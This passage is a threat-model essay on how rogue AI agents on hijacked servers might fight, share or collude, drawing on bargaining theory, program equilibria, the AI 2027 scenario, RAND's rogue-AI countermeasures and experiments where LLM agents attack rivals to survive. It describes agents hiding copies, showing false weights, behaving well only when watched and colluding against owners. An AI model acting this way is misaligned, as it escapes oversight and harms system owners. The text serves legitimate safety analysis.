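Giving up hosts can also shift the balance of power, because the side that receives them gains computing power for its next attack. Fearon illustrates this problem with the Soviet demand in 1939 for some small Finnish islands, which Finland refused partly because it expected further demands. He finds that this leads to war only if even the smallest possible concession sharply changes the odds of winning. Systems that divide thousands of similar servers can trade them a few at a time, but a single cluster with most of the good chips would be much harder to hand over.

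### Servers with room for one model

Some servers cannot hold two agents at once because their models do not fit in memory together. Fearon doubts that indivisible goods often explain wars, because opponents can usually take turns, draw lots or compensate each other with something else. He mentions mafia families that used lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

Rival AI systems could fight, divide hosts or bargain. They could use the same chip on alternate days and lose little time switching, since a 35 GB model loads from a fast disk in well under a minute. They could also divide the servers between them, which would avoid switching and let each system close its own servers to other intruders.

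If there were only one server, the two systems could toss a coin for it. If the server were worth 10, the toss would be worth 5 to each system on average, compared with 3 from fighting at the same odds. Powell uses this argument to show that a deal is possible even when the good can't be divided. The deal could still fail because the loser of the toss may refuse to leave.

Taking turns has the same weakness, because each day the system whose turn has ended still controls the machine and could lock the other out. Dividing the pool requires less trust, since neither system has to let the other into its servers, though each must still refrain from attacking. Sharing arrangements largely remove Fearon's third cause of war, but either system could still break its promises.

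### Programs that read each other's code

Programs may be able to make promises that people cannot. In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), the players in a game submit programs that choose for them, and each program can read the other's text. One such program cooperates if the other's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

With the payoffs of the twin dilemma, two players who submit this program share the server and get 3 each. If one player submits anything else, the other's program evicts, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Even a selfish player therefore can't gain by switching alone. Each program checks whether the other is the same, so the players don't have to guess, as the twins did, that both will make the same choice.

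Tennenholtz also proved that programs of this kind can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the pool worth 10, they could enforce a 7–3 split as well as an even one.

The original program is fragile because one extra space in its text makes it defect. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's solutions "very brittle" and study programs that run the other program to see what it does, so that two programs that act alike treat each other alike. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, also looked for less fragile programs. Two programs that simulate each other could run forever, but they can avoid this by cooperating at random a small share of the time without simulating.

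Programs might also help when agents don't know each other's strength. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* considers agents that can make conditional commitments and conditionally disclose private information. For example, an agent might reveal how many servers it holds only if the other agent's code prevents that agent from using the information in an attack.

All this works only if the code each program reads is the code the other runs. In Tennenholtz's model, a computer receives both programs and runs them as submitted. Two rogue agents on hijacked servers would have no trusted computer to do this. One could show the other a harmless set of weights and run a different set, or show its real weights but hide its instructions.

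Nobody can reliably predict what a large model will do by reading its weights, so even if one agent honestly disclosed them, the other would have to run the model and test it. The tests could mislead, since a model may behave well only when there are signs that someone is watching, as the small OLMo model sometimes did. Disclosing the weights would also let a rival search for the agent's weaknesses.

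Hidden copies are even harder to rule out, because inspecting an agent's known copies would not reveal any others. An agent could let its rival inspect every copy on the servers they had divided while other copies attacked from elsewhere under a different name.

The two systems might make a more modest arrangement on a single server. They could agree on a short program, which both could read in full, that gives each the chip in turn. Some server processors can sign a statement of which software they are running, so each system could check that the other had not replaced the program. This would protect the agreement on that server but would not stop either system from attacking the other's hosts elsewhere.

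### The deal in AI 2027

In the well-known scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), two AI systems solve this problem by replacing themselves. The scenario describes a race between an American and a Chinese company to build superhuman AI. In one ending, the two governments think they are making peace, but the terms are a compromise between their AI systems. The systems jointly create a successor, Consensus-1, which inherits goals from both.

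If both old systems gave up their hardware to a joint successor, they would not have to rely on later promises, because neither would remain to break them. Each would still have to be sure that the successor had the agreed goals and that the other system had kept no copy of itself.

*AI 2027 Response*, a critique of the scenario, doubts that the first condition can be met. It argues that a model's values are tied to its whole architecture, and that extracting them for use in another model might take too long even if somebody knew how. The two systems might therefore prefer to fight, or to agree on a lottery in which the loser is eliminated. The lottery has the same weakness as Powell's coin toss, because it works only if the loser accepts the result.

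The scenario's writers chose its ending, so it illustrates how a deal could work and is no evidence that real systems would make one.

### People as a common opponent

The two systems would have a strong reason for a truce if people were trying to remove both. A fight can crash servers and alert their owners, who may then remove both systems. If this raised what each system loses by fighting from 2 to 4, a fight at even odds would be worth only 1 to each, and the range of splits both would accept would widen to between 1–9 and 9–1. The systems could also warn each other about new defences.

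However, defenders can be useful against a rival. An agent could anonymously report a server that only its rival was using, so that the owner would remove the rival. Defenders could also offer one system something in return for information about the other. If two systems kept a truce because defenders threatened them both, the truce would weaken as the defenders did. A system that expected to be the weaker of the two once the truce ended might break it early, for the same reason that an early system might attack a newcomer.

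A truce between rogue agents could well be worse for people than a fight. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides failures in groups of AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Two rogue agents that agreed to divide up hijacked servers would avoid conflict by colluding against the owners. The paper's seven risk factors include information asymmetries and problems of commitment and trust, which are close to Fearon's two main causes of war.

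### Language-model agents short of energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested whether agents would kill each other for a scarce resource. They adapted Sugarscape, a simulation from the 1990s in which simple agents compete for food on a grid. In their version, each agent is a language model that uses energy at every step and dies when it runs out. The instructions list what agents can do, including sharing energy and killing others to take theirs, but give them no goal.

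In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no other source of energy. Staying still used 1 unit per step, so each could survive about 20 steps, or roughly twice as long by killing the other. Some trials added one sentence describing the agents as players in a simulation game.

| Model | Attacked, standard instructions | Attacked, told it was a game | Shared, standard instructions |
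|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Masumori and Ikegami say that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in this test. Every rate is a multiple of one-sixth, so there were probably only six trials for each model and set of instructions. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five trials under the standard instructions and in one when told it was a game, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

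Masumori and Ikegami think GPT-4o's drop may mean that it attacked out of a genuine survival instinct and wasn't just playing a game. The model could equally have been acting out whatever kind of story the instructions suggested. Another of their experiments also counts against a simple survival instinct. They told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a strip of poison that would soon kill them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had attacked in half of the scarcity trials, went for the treasure every time.

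The rules also favoured attacking much more than a real server would. They included no penalty for attacking and no chance of failure, so a selfish agent could not do better by splitting the energy. Five of the eight models still never attacked under the standard instructions. With no risk of losing a fight to deter them, they may have held back because of training against causing harm, or some may not have inferred that they would gain by killing.

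An agent on a hijacked server would have to weigh the chance that evicting a rival would fail or alert the owner. It might also view an unfamiliar process differently from another agent it can talk to. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about newer agents, but the differences between models suggest that scarcity alone doesn't determine whether an agent attacks.

### Core War

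In *Digital Red Queen* (2026), Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues from MIT and the Japanese company Sakana AI studied how well a language model can write programs that fight. They used Core War, a 1984 programming game in which small programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer, typically 8,000 cells, and try to crash each other. A warrior can overwrite an opponent's code, copy itself elsewhere or search the memory for opponents.

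GPT-4.1 mini wrote warriors and repeatedly altered them, and the researchers kept the better ones. Their first experiment developed warriors against one human-written opponent at a time. Together, these specialists beat or tied with 96.3% of 294 human-written warriors, but a typical one beat or tied with only 27.9%. The second experiment ran in rounds, and each new warrior fought the winners of earlier rounds. Over the rounds, warriors became better against human-written opponents they had never fought.

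Malware's kill lists work only against rivals that someone has already studied, a weakness they share with the specialist warriors in Core War. The Core War results suggest that an AI system could develop a more general way of removing rivals by practising against many of them. Warriors that ran many threads tended to do best, because an opponent had to stop every thread. Botnets such as 0cl use several ways of restarting for much the same reason.

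Separate runs of the experiment came to behave more alike, although their code stayed just as varied. The effect was weak and appeared only when the researchers combined many runs. If AI systems converged in the same way when searching for hosts, their pools of hosts would overlap more, but the experiment did not test that.

It also cannot show whether AI systems would choose to fight, because the scoring rewards killing. In a battle between two warriors, each scores 1 if both survive to the end, but a warrior that kills its opponent halfway through scores 1.5. Warriors cannot negotiate, and the simulated computer has no owner who might notice the fight. The language model wrote the warriors before the battles and made no decisions during them.

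### RAND's digital vermin

People might one day deliberately start a contest for hosts. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, examines what the United States could do about a rogue AI that had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe. It considers nuclear explosions in space to damage electronics, a shutdown of the internet, and AI tools that would compete with the rogue AI or remove it.

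One of these tools is "digital vermin", an idea that Vermeer credits to a RAND colleague, Edward Geist. These programs would copy themselves from host to host and use up computing power, much like mining malware, but on useless calculations instead of earning coins. This would leave the rogue AI less computing power to run on, and the programs would not have to find or recognise it. Vermeer compares them to a pest released into an ecosystem that a new species is taking over.

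The idea fits the two-strain model of botnets, in which one strain can win without removing the other. Blocking a rival might take little processing power, because a program that only filled a chip's memory could prevent a large model from loading.

Vermeer says the vermin would need to be good at breaking into systems and able to change themselves as the rogue AI responded. Ideally they would also have a kill switch, so that people could remove them afterwards. Vermeer thinks the hacking ability is realistic, because a rogue AI this dangerous would presumably have similar skills, but is unsure whether the vermin could adapt fast enough to survive. The kill switch might be a weakness, since the rogue AI could find and use it.

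The plan also assumes that the rogue AI hasn't already secured its hosts against the vermin. This is a serious gap, because even fairly simple malware closes the entry points it used. Vermin that couldn't enter the rogue AI's servers would still spread to everyone else's. That would deny the rogue AI new hosts, but it would also slow down hospitals and banks, and the rogue AI would keep the computing power of the servers it already held.

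Vermeer's alternative is a "hunter/killer AI" that would find the rogue AI and delete it. This tool could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have only the machines it could break into. But the tool might need so much independence to defeat the rogue AI that people could no longer control it. Vermeer considers AI tools more promising than the other two options, though highly speculative.

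Vermeer treats a kill switch for digital vermin as optional, because stopping the rogue AI might matter more than cleaning up afterwards. Even the Welchia worm, which was apparently meant to repair computers, made some of them unstable. Digital vermin without a kill switch would be much harder to remove, because their makers would have designed them to survive a capable AI's attempts to do so.
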